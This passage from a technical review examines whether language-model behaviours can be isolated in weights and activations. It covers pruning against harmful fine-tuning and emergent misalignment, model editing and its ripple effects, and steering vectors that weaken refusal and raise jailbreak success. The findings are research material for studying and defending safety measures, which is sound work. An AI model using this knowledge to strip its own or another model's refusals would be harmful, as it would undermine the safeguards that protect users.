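The pruned models still learned the narrow behavior. A judge rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each model's answers showed it, and pruned and unpruned models scored nearly the same after fine-tuning, even on the prompts the researchers had used to choose which weights to prune. So pruning had not simply made the models worse at learning. It did sometimes harm other skills. For example, Qwen 14B became clearly worse at writing code after pruning based on the extreme-sports data.

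This is a finer separation than the removal of harmful answers, because the narrow and broad behaviors come from the same training examples. The evidence is also more limited, because the test for broad misbehavior used only eight questions, each in two formats, and would have missed kinds of misbehavior that those questions don't prompt.

### Single weights and broad directions

Ponkshe and colleagues also studied harmful fine-tuning, but they found no directions in the weights that were specific to safety. To get candidates, they subtracted a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. A standard decomposition ranks the directions in which the two versions differ most. The highest-ranked directions form the candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the change Δ that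 lay within this subspace:

new weights = safety-trained weights + PΔ

Here P is the projection onto the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain much of the harmful learning and little of the mathematical learning.

The table shows how much of each kind of learning remained when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions. A value of 100% would mean that the full effect of fine-tuning remained. The percentages are calculated from their rounded scores.

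| Model | Mathematics, safety directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harmfulness, safety directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smallest models, the safety directions carried about twice as much of both the harmful and the mathematical learning as random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are simply the ones along which any training has a large effect. The three larger models fit this less well, because their safety directions carried a larger share of the harmful learning than of the mathematical learning. But fine-tuning improved those models' mathematics by only 7 to 11 points, so a one-point difference changes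 the percentages considerably.

After fine-tuning on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, removing the safety directions reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random directions did, but it reduced mathematical skill faster.

They also measured how far the main directions of different changes overlapped. The overlap was greatest between harmful fine-tuning and training on mathematics. If safety had its own subspace, harmful fine-tuning should have overlapped most with safety training, because both would act on that subspace, in opposite ways. However, harmful fine-tuning and mathematics training started from the same model and used the same training settings, which may explain some of their similarity.

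These findings don't contradict the pruning results. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights, and 0.001% of them is roughly 168. A scattered set of 168 weights could strongly affect harmful answers while barely affecting which broad directions rank highest, whereas removing even one such direction alters nearly every weight in the change. Orgad and colleagues also excluded weights that ordinary tasks needed. Ponkshe and colleagues built their subspaces without this step and tested models no larger than seven billion parameters. At that size, Orgad and colleagues found that separation in Qwen had significant drawbacks.

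Most of the pruning experiments concern an ability the model already has, while the subspace experiments concern what it learns next. The closest comparison is the work on emergent misalignment, where pruning did affect harmful learning selectively. Ponkshe and colleagues limit their claim to linear subspaces, and they accept that adding a direction to a particular model's activations can control refusal. Their results give strong reason to doubt defenses that filter broad "unsafe" directions out of a customer's fine-tuning. Pruning a model before the customer trains it looks more promising, although nobody knows how well it would work against a dataset unlike the three that Orgad and colleagues tried.

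## Editing one fact: how far the change spreads

Model editing tests the fourth premise on a single fact rather than a whole ability. When a developer changes one fact, the model's answers about other facts should stay the same unless those facts follow from the edited one. For the best-known editing methods, a short derivation predicts which other answers will change.

### An MLP as a store of keys and values

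An MLP first uses a matrix and a nonlinear function to turn its input vector into a list of unit activations, the key k. A second matrix, W, then turns the key into the value v = Wk, which the MLP adds to the running sum. In ROME, Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table, in which the key represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value carries facts about it.

To relocate the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME takes three steps:

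1. *Find the key.* Run the model on several texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the keys at the last token. Call the result k\*.
2. *Find the new value.* Search by gradient descent for an output v\* at that token that makes the model answer "Rome".
3. *Change the matrix.* Alter W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the values of other stored keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the stored keys, and let C = KKᵀ, which measures how strongly each pair of units is active together. Researchers call C a covariance, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Adding Δ to W changes the stored values by ΔK, so the total squared change is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. The edit must change the output for k\* by r = v\* − Wk\*.

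Each row d of Δ must therefore make dCdᵀ as small as possible while dk\* equals the matching entry of r. Setting the derivative to zero with a Lagrange multiplier μ gives 2dC = μk\*ᵀ, so d is a multiple of k\*ᵀC⁻¹. The constraint fixes the multiple, and stacking the rows gives

Δ = r (k\*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

When any other key k enters the edited layer, the output changes by

Δk = r × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

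The fraction is the covariance-weighted overlap between k and the edited key. It equals 1 for the edited key itself and 0 for keys with no weighted overlap. Every other key receives the same correction r, scaled up or down by this fraction. If a museum's key resembles the tower's, the edit therefore also shifts the output for the museum toward Rome.

MEMIT, which edits many facts at once across several layers, behaves similarly. It replaces ROME's strict requirement with a penalty, weighted by λ, on changing the outputs for stored keys. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) gives an update rule for MEMIT that, for a single fact, reduces to the formula above with λ added to the denominator. A larger λ shrinks the correction for the edited fact and for every other key in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same.

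### A worked example with two units

Suppose keys have only two units, one active for landmarks and one for things in Paris. Many stored facts use the landmark unit and few use the Paris unit, so let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Eiffel Tower's key, k\*, is (1, 1), so k\*ᵀC⁻¹ is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The table shows how much of the correction reaches three other invented keys, with and without the weighting.

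| Subject | Key | Share of the correction without C | Share of the correction with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (1, 0) | 50% | 20% |
| Louvre | (1, 0.5) | 75% | 60% |
| Paris Métro | (0, 1) | 50% | 80% |

The weighting shifts the correction away from the landmark direction, which many facts use, and toward the Paris direction. The edit therefore disturbs facts about the Golden Gate Bridge less and facts about the Métro more. Whether the model's answer changes also depends on how confident it was and on what later layers do with the correction.

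Other facts about the tower itself are harder to protect. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Tower" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is in" or "was designed by". The overlap is therefore 1, and the correction applies in full whichever Δ is chosen. The other facts are protected only if v\* changes the tower's location and nothing else, so editing methods add a penalty to the search for v\* to encourage this.

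In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) give evidence that edits spill over through shared parts of keys. They split the keys of 10,000 entities into a part that is similar across entities and a part that varies. They then edited Llama 3 8B with false facts from CounterFact, a dataset that also has questions about neighboring subjects. To measure the role of the shared part, they divided the squared size of an edit's effect through that part by the squared size of its whole effect. Under MEMIT, the ratio was 28% for the edited facts and 68% for neighboring facts that should not have changed.

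Their method, SUIT, removes the shared part from the key before computing the update and restricts the correction to two directions. After 1,000 edits in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer for 99.7% of the edited facts and kept 74.2% of the neighboring answers, compared with 28.2% after MEMIT. Park and colleagues tested only facts that the model had answered correctly before editing, so the comparison is fair to both methods.

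### Wanted and unwanted ripples

An edit that changed nothing else would also be a failure. If a developer edits a model to change a person's birthplace from Paris to Rome, the model should also change the person's country of birth to Italy, but it should leave their profession alone. A new country and a new profession would both be ripple effects, but only the new country is wanted, because it follows from the edit.

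RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests for both. Its questions about wanted ripples include:

- logical consequences, such as a man becoming someone's brother once the edit gives them the same father;
- two-step questions that pass through the edited fact, such as the country of the city where someone was born;
- questions that use another name for the edited subject.

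It checks for unwanted ripples by testing whether the model still knows unrelated properties of the same subject and other correct answers to the edited question. For example, adding a new sibling for someone should not erase their existing siblings.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, took edits from RippleEdits but built their own sets of related facts. For an edit that replaces the US president, the first lady belongs to the set that should change, and the capital and currency belong to the set that should stay. They applied each edit to GPT-J and computed two rates:

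positive ripple rate = facts with the correct new answer / all facts that should change

negative ripple rate = facts that were right before and wrong after / all facts that should stay

They averaged each rate over the edits. The table shows the results for five editing methods.

| Method | Positive ripple rate | Negative ripple rate |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47% | 65.92% |
| MEMIT | 58.17% | 65.85% |
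| PMET | 58.93% | 66.28% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83% | 71.19% |
| GLAME | 68.23% | 54.46% |
| Average | 62.53% | 64.74% |

On average, 62.53% of the facts that should have changed got the right new answer, and 64.74% of those that should have stayed the same were disturbed. The second figure may understate the loss, because its denominator includes facts the model never knew. For example, if the model knew eight of ten facts and lost six, the rate is 60%, although the model lost 75% of what it knew. The first figure may be slightly too high, because it includes facts for which the model already gave the "new" answer before the edit.

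These figures overstate the damage to a typical fact, because the facts tested for staying unchanged are mostly about the edited subject itself. Their keys can be identical to the edited fact's key, and then the full correction applies to them too. An unrelated fact, such as another country's currency, would be damaged much less.

GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to take related facts into account, had the best score on both measures. A better method can therefore increase wanted ripples while reducing unwanted ones. Huang and colleagues also grouped the edits by how similar the keys were. Unwanted ripples became more common as similarity rose. Wanted ripples were most common at moderate similarity and could become less common at high similarity when neighboring facts needed different new answers. This is expected from the derivation, because a single correction cannot send two nearly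 identical keys to very different values.

The proposed repair, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, chooses the new values for an edited fact and its consequences together. It penalizes large corrections to keys that resemble protected ones, and it rejects edits when it cannot find good values for them. The next table compares it with AlphaEdit on the RippleEdits questions after 839 edits to Llama 3 8B. The totals include rejected edits, which made up 3.7% of the requests.

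| Type of question | AlphaEdit | Joint Neighborhood Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Two-step questions (should change) | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Other properties of the subject (should stay) | 55.7% | 72.4% |
| Other correct answers to the edited question (should stay) | 41.4% | 63.8% |

The improvement is substantial, but someone has to list the related facts before each edit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list cannot guarantee the right result for facts outside it. The same problem arises in unlearning a fact along with everything that implies it.

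### Damage as a function of distance

A benchmark built from logical relations misses changes to facts that have no logical connection to the edit. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure these by plotting damage against distance in meaning. For a target concept c, their ripple curve is

R(x) = average of [accuracy before − accuracy after], over all concepts at distance x from c

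A perfectly contained change would give a curve that is high at zero and flat at zero everywhere else.

They applied this to unlearning rather than to editing single facts. They extracted 584 topics, such as anthrax, from the biology questions in WMDP and found the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles to each. A language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, producing 352,961 different questions. An article's distance from a topic depends on the similarity between numerical representations of the articles. When human judges compared two articles, they mostly agreed with the distance ranking if one was close to the topic and the other far away, but not if both were far away.

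All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B did the most damage near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered on more distant topics. Accuracy recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject, but with TAR and Gradient Difference it fell steeply and stayed low even on distant topics. Earlier evaluations of the same models had found little loss on MMLU, a general exam, so MMLU scores did not reveal most of these differences.

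Accuracy also fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same or closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. If so, a low WMDP score greatly overstates how much a model has unlearned. But the two sets of questions probably also differ in difficulty, since WMDP tests expert knowledge and the new questions come from encyclopedia articles. A method that removed only expert knowledge would produce a similar gap.

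They also repeated the experiment on other models, found nearly identical curves, and concluded that the curve is a property of the unlearning method, not the model. The evidence is better for ELM, which they tested on four model families, than for RMU, which they tested on two. Similar curves don't rule out a contribution from the networks, because models that learned from similar English text may have similar entanglement and so produce similar curves.

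### Predicting ripples from similar activations

Distance in meaning is an imperfect guide, because the derivation depends on overlap between keys, and two facts can have similar keys for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict ripples directly from a model's activations. Their score, CLaRE, is the cosine between two activation vectors:

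CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the model's activation vector for fact i at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the layers that causal tracing associates with facts. Computing it requires only running the model partway on each fact, without editing it.

They then edited three models with five methods, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one, and measured how much each edit shifted the model's output on the unedited fact. The Spearman correlation between CLaRE and this shift was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 means both rank the pairs in the same order. An earlier method that compares the two facts' gradients had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 and needed nearly three times as much memory.

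This is good evidence that shared representation and damage are correlated, but the correlations are probably higher than they would be for ordinary facts, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of ripple sizes, and a wide range makes a ranking easier to predict. For Llama 3, a second analysis of the shift in raw outputs gave lower correlations, of 0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88. A shift in the output also may not change the answer. The experiment does not establish that similarity causes the ripples, because nobody altered the similarity between facts while holding everything else fixed.

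The score also reveals connections that a person would be unlikely to guess. Baser and colleagues computed it for 11,427 facts in GPT-J and linked every pair with a score above 0.7. Kate Winslet's citizenship had links to 1,257 other facts, and Audrey Hepburn's birthplace to 1,222. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A developer could use these links to choose which facts to protect during an edit, though Baser and colleagues have not tested whether that reduces the damage.

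### AlphaEdit's guarantee and its leak

ROME and MEMIT accept some disturbance to stored facts and try to keep it small. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to eliminate it. Let K₀ be a matrix of keys for knowledge that should stay the same. AlphaEdit constructs a projection P that deletes every direction these keys use, so that PK₀ = 0, and it allows only changes of the form ΔP. The protected values then cannot move:

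(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

In the two-unit example, suppose all the protected keys lie along the landmark direction. The projection turns the tower's key from (1, 1) into (0, 1), so the edit uses only the Paris direction. The Golden Gate Bridge now receives none of the correction. The Louvre still receives 50% and the Métro 100%, because their keys were not protected.

If the guarantee held for a large sample of a model's knowledge, it would come close to the strong form of the separability assumption. But it requires a direction in which no protected key has a component. Suppose the developer adds one more protected key, (1, 0.1). The protected keys now span the whole plane, so any change to the weights alters the output for at least one of them. If the developer treats the 0.1 as zero and makes the edit anyway, the output for the new key shifts by 10% of the correction.

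Real models are in the same position. As Liu and colleagues explain, the protected keys typically use every available direction at least slightly, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating directions with a singular value below a threshold, such as 0.02, as unused. Liu and colleagues measured the resulting disturbance, which they call knowledge leakage:

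leakage = ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where V₀ contains the original values. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which makes no guarantee. A method that assumes the leak is zero has no reason to limit it, whereas MEMIT penalizes disturbance at every edit.

The approximation does not refute the weak form of the assumption, because each edit leaks only a little and a developer who needs to correct ten facts may never notice. The approximation also doesn't explain AlphaEdit's poor result in the table of ripple rates, which came from single edits. The more likely cause is that facts about the same subject share a key, and no projection can protect a key while also changing its value.

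### Collapse after thousands of edits

Small disturbances add up when a developer keeps editing the same model. Liu and colleagues tested three models with 2,000 edits, one fact at a time. Without protection for earlier edits, all three models ended up giving the new answer for none of the edited facts, and their MMLU scores collapsed. When each update also penalized changes to the keys of earlier edits, the models gave the new answer for 95.6% to 98.0% of the facts.

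Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why making each update avoid the keys of earlier ones preserves general ability as well as earlier edits. If successive updates never point in opposing directions, this restriction makes the total change to the weights smaller. Without it, overlapping updates accumulate along the same directions. The protection worked far less well when they made edits at the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject. Many prompts end in a common word such as "is", so their keys overlap heavily. Even with the protection, all three models collapsed within 2,000 edits in this version.

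Whether edits succeed seems to depend on the number of separate updates as well as the number of facts. Park and colleagues used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Llama 3. When they applied the edits in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer for 76.2% of the facts, but with batches of 10 it did so for none.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the damage inside the weight matrices. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple input–output links:

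W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each link reads the input along one direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the strength σᵢ and writes the result along another direction uᵢ. The strongest links come first. Zhang and colleagues report three findings about Llama 3 8B:

- When they kept only the strongest links, up to 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 62.6% of its performance on a set of language-understanding tasks.
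- Random changes of a fixed size did the most harm when they affected the strongest links and almost none when they affected the weakest.
- During 2,000 edits with MEMIT, the strongest directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to where they began.

This suggests that models collapse because repeated edits corrupt the few directions that general ability depends on most. The timing fits only roughly, since performance began to deteriorate rapidly after about 1,000 edits, but the similarity between the old and new sets of strong links dropped sharply only after about 1,500. Individual directions rotated more gradually, so their rotation may have done harm earlier.

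Preventing the rotation gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues built REVIVE, which deletes from any editing method's update every part that reads from or writes to one of the strongest directions. After 10,000 edits with REVIVE, Llama 3 models kept an average of 86.34% of their performance on the language tasks. Without it, performance had fallen to almost zero by 3,000 edits with MEMIT and collapsed after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. REVIVE also limited how much the weights grew. In one layer of GPT-J, their norm rose from 106 to 20,947 under MEMIT but only to 163 with REVIVE. REVIVE could therefore work partly by keeping the total change small, as in Liu and colleagues' theorem, and not only by avoiding the strongest directions.

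BetaEdit, the repair from Liu and colleagues, makes three changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty on disturbing protected knowledge, penalizes changes to earlier edits, and periodically recalculates the projection to cover those edits too. On Llama 3, removing either the restored penalty or the recalculated projection led to collapse within 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, removing either made little difference, so the leak is not equally destructive in every network.

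Both repairs prevent collapse much better than they prevent damage to neighboring facts. After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3 gave the new answer for 73.2% of the edited facts and still scored 57.4% on MMLU. But its accuracy on CounterFact's neighboring questions had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%. REVIVE shows the same pattern on an easier test, which only compares the probabilities the model gives to the new and original answers. The table gives results for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits with MEMIT and with NSE, which edits selected neurons.

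| Method | Edited facts: new answer more likely | Neighboring facts: original answer more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.0% | 89.7% |
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6% | 62.2% |
| NSE | 77.6% | 86.1% |
| NSE with REVIVE | 98.9% | 65.7% |

With MEMIT, REVIVE improved both edit success and the preservation of neighboring facts, because MEMIT alone had broken the model. With NSE, which had not broken the model, REVIVE made more edits succeed but did much more damage to neighboring facts. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method can preserve neighboring facts by failing to make its edits. That is a reasonable objection to NSE's high preservation score, but NSE did succeed on most of the edited facts. With methods like these, developers who want the last fifth of the edits to succeed have to accept wrong answers about many facts they didn't mean to change.

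## Steering: what else an added direction changes

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't cause the lasting damage that builds up over thousands of edits. The fourth premise still matters while the vector is active, because every later layer processes the altered activations.

### Building a steering vector

The usual method starts with two sets of examples that differ in one trait, such as answers that admit uncertainty and answers that don't. The researcher runs the model on both sets and records its activations at one layer and one token. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two sets, the steering vector is

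d = μ₊ − μ₋

Subtracting the average activations of two sets of examples cancels whatever the sets have in common, but any accidental difference between them remains. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that tracks uncertainty and one that tracks the length of the answer. If the uncertain answers average (6, 4) and the confident ones (2, 3), the steering vector is the difference, (4, 1). Adding it makes answers more uncertain but also slightly longer, because the uncertain examples happened to be longer. Better examples would fix this, but not the side effects that come from overlapping features in the network.

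Contrastive activation addition, a popular version of the method, uses pairs of multiple-choice examples that are identical except for the letter of the chosen answer. This reduces accidental differences within each pair.

Researchers then either add the vector to the activations at a chosen strength or remove the part of the activations that lies along it. They choose the layer and strength by trial and error. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of the way through each model and, for methods that add a vector, whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. It rejected any combination that changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount, then kept the one that worked best on a separate set of examples. Without this filter, steering often worked better, but its side effects on other behaviors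 often more than doubled. The damage from a steering vector therefore depends partly on how carefully researchers choose the layer and strength.

### Side effects across many behaviors

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less, or to show less social bias, and then measured the behaviors they had not targeted. Their entanglement score is

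entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

where the average covers every test outside the target. If three such tests change by +3, −4 and 0 points, the score is √(25/3), or about 2.9. Squaring gives large changes extra weight, and it counts improvements as well as damage.

To separate the two, Siu and colleagues classified 990 off-target changes, leaving out a test of political views, where neither direction counts as better. They found 515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial ones and 132 that were zero. Harmful changes made up 60% of the nonzero changes but 84.3% of the sum of squares, so they were typically larger as well as more common.

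The table shows entanglement scores in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. The share of the squared score that came from harmful changes is in brackets.

| Behavior tested | After removing refusals | After reducing hallucination | After reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behavior, such as sycophancy | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
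| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Well over half of the squared total comes from removing refusals, which is something an attacker would do rather than a safety measure. The 84.3% figure is therefore weaker evidence about protective steering than it seems. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination or bias had smaller side effects, but the published breakdown implies that roughly 70% to 80% of their squared total was still harmful.

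Reasoning hardly changed in any column, so a developer who checked only a reasoning benchmark would conclude that steering had no side effects. Other effects were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma agree more with left-leaning statements and Llama more with right-leaning ones. Steering Llama toward better moral judgment improved its score by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods that improved the score also made the model more biased.

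Conditional steering reduces some of these effects by applying the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target behavior. It worked well for refusal, where harmful requests are easy to recognize, but poorly for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions the method used for comparison.

The benchmark is limited to small models, and Siu and colleagues cut off written answers after 64 tokens. A language model judged the social behaviors, and human raters agreed with it less often than with the judges used for refusal and hallucination. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may cause the side effects, but they did not test this.

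### Unrelated traits and the refusal of harmful requests

The effect on refusal matters because a developer might steer a model's personality without expecting its safety to change. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters for this risk. They built vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy, then measured how often the steered models complied with harmful requests.

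With plain requests, most vectors changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised the success rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. The meaning of a trait was a poor predictor of how steering toward it would affect compliance. Steering toward sycophancy unsurprisingly made models more compliant, but steering toward cooperation with other AI systems made them more resistant.

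The angle between a trait's vector and the model's refusal direction was a much better predictor of the vector's effect on attack success. The refusal direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. For one type of attack, the correlation between a vector's cosine with this direction and its effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models. Vectors that pointed away from refusal helped the attacks, as the overlap calculation for added directions predicts. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, the correlation was only 0.15.

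Steering also changed how often Qwen models refused harmless requests. A self-awareness vector, which pointed away from refusal, made them refuse fewer. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which pointed toward refusal, made them refuse many more. So one trait vector can make a model less safe and another can make it less useful, even though neither trait appears related to refusal.

To test whether the overlap caused these effects, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered again. This reduced the average change in attack success by 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the overlap caused some of the effect but not most of it. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the refusal component after it is removed.

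### A loss that ordinary checks miss

Sometimes a developer wants to change refusal itself. Safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé III, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to reduce this over-refusal and then checked three kinds of specificity:

- *General:* whether the model keeps its fluency, knowledge and mathematical skill.
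- *Control:* whether it still refuses plainly harmful requests.
- *Robustness:* whether it still refuses them when someone adds a jailbreak.

They found that earlier evaluations of steering usually covered the first, occasionally the second and almost never the third.

One of their five methods is explicitly designed to separate false refusals from justified ones. It builds a vector for each, makes the false-refusal vector orthogonal (at right angles) to the justified-refusal vector, and removes only the orthogonal part from the model's activations. The table shows this method's results. The safety score is 1 minus a classifier's rating of how harmful the answers were.

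| Model | Change in MMLU (points) | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −1 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | −2 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | +2 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all four models, although the steering looked safe on the first two checks and three of the models responded better to plain harmful requests. Robustness also fell with the other methods, even though Goyal and Daumé III had included examples of justified refusals when building their vectors.

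A safety margin could explain why the ordinary checks missed this. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal exceeds 1. A plain harmful request produces a signal of 3, and the same request with a jailbreak produces 1.5. If steering lowers both by 0.8, the model still refuses the plain request at 2.2 but answers the jailbreak at 0.7. The plain request has a margin of 2, so a test that uses only plain requests like this one would find no damage until steering lowered the signal by that much.

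### Can the harm be separated from the intended effect?

These results seem to suggest that steering always puts safety at risk. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that much of the harm comes from a part of the vector that contributes little to its purpose. If v is the steering vector, their correction is

v\* = v − (r · v)r

where r is a direction of length 1. It is called a rank-one correction because it removes a single direction. The formula is the same as in the audit, but there r was the standard refusal direction, and here an optimization procedure finds it. The procedure searches for the r that best preserves refusals of harmful requests, subject to two constraints:

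1. On prompts about the steered trait, the model's output must stay close to its output with the original vector.
2. On harmless prompts, the model must not become more likely to refuse than it was without steering.

Each constraint has a weight in the optimization. The weight rises when the current r violates the constraint and falls when r satisfies it, so the researchers don't have to set the weights by hand.

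They tested the correction on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over these traits and seven conditions. One condition was plain requests and the other six were jailbreaks, three of which were not used in the search for r.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
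|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The correction removed nearly all of the added risk in Llama and lowered risk in the Qwen models below its level without steering. On average, the corrected vectors kept 87.6% of the intended effect in Qwen 14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. False refusals barely changed on ordinary instructions. On harmless requests designed to sound dangerous, they rose by up to about 4 percentage points in Llama and by less in the Qwen models, compared with the original vector.

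This is good evidence that a developer can get the intended effect while avoiding most of the loss of safety. It is weaker evidence that the original vector consisted of a useful part and a harmful part, because subtracting a vector's component along a learned direction can also add something new. Suppose the first number in a vector represents the intended trait and the second represents refusal, and that v is (1, 0), with no refusal component. If the search finds r = (0.6, −0.8), subtracting v's component along r gives (0.64, 0.48), which adds a push toward refusal.

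Such a push might be part of the reason the corrected Qwen models were safer than the unsteered ones, but it cannot be the whole reason. The search favors this push because its main objective keeps improving after refusals return to their original level. If the vector simply pushed toward refusal, reversing its sign should push away from refusal and make attacks succeed more often. Li and Kasneci tested both signs at several strengths, and attack success never rose more than 5 points above the unsteered level for any attack.

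The two constraints were also essential. When the researchers dropped both for Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 percentage points and the intended effect reversed. Removing a two-dimensional space instead of one direction from Qwen 7B's power-seeking vector lowered attack success slightly further but cut the intended effect by more than half. The safety cost is separable here only in a limited sense, because a good direction exists but nearby alternatives do considerable damage.

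Other work gives less support for separation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, which found that making trait vectors orthogonal did not stop the traits from interfering with each other. The next table compares the three direct tests involving refusal.

| Work | Models | Purpose of steering | Direction protected or removed | Outcome |
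|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Six, 3–32 billion parameters | Traits such as self-awareness | Standard refusal direction | Steering's effect on attack success fell by 11–25% |
| Goyal and Daumé III | Four, 2–8 billion | Fewer false refusals | Standard refusal direction | Plain refusals held, but safety under attack fell by 9–25 points |
| Li and Kasneci | Three, 7–14 billion | Corrigibility, power-seeking, self-awareness | Direction learned by optimization | Attack success returned to about the unsteered level or below |

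Model size cannot explain the disagreement, because the size ranges overlap and two of the studies used the same Qwen models. The choice of direction explains more of it. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removing the standard direction also failed to restore safety, while removing the learned direction from the same vectors worked. A vector can still change a behavior even if it is orthogonal to a direction measured in advance.

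The purpose of steering probably matters too. Self-awareness has no obvious connection to refusal, but false and justified refusals are two uses of the same behavior, so separating those two should be harder. The learned correction would be worth testing on a vector meant to reduce over-refusal. The correction also protects only what its objective covers. For example, nothing in the optimization would prevent a shift in the model's political views, and the constraint that preserves the original vector's output might preserve such a shift.

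### Giving some directions more protection

A developer can instead try to limit the damage to all other features at once. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and f the direction of some other feature. Steering changes the reading of that feature by f · (x − h). They define collateral damage as the average squared change over all such features, which equals

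(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ measures how much damage a change along each direction does. Nobody can list every feature in a network, so COAST estimates Σ as the average of hhᵀ over the model's activations on a sample of text. Directions with large activations in that sample get more protection. COAST then finds the x that does the least damage while having the same length as h and a chosen cosine with the steering direction.

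Suppose, for example, that activations have three numbers and steering acts along the first. The original activation is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the steered one must have 0.6 as its first number and a length of 1. Changing the second number carries ten times the penalty of changing the third. The penalty for changing the first number is the same for every choice, so the table omits it.

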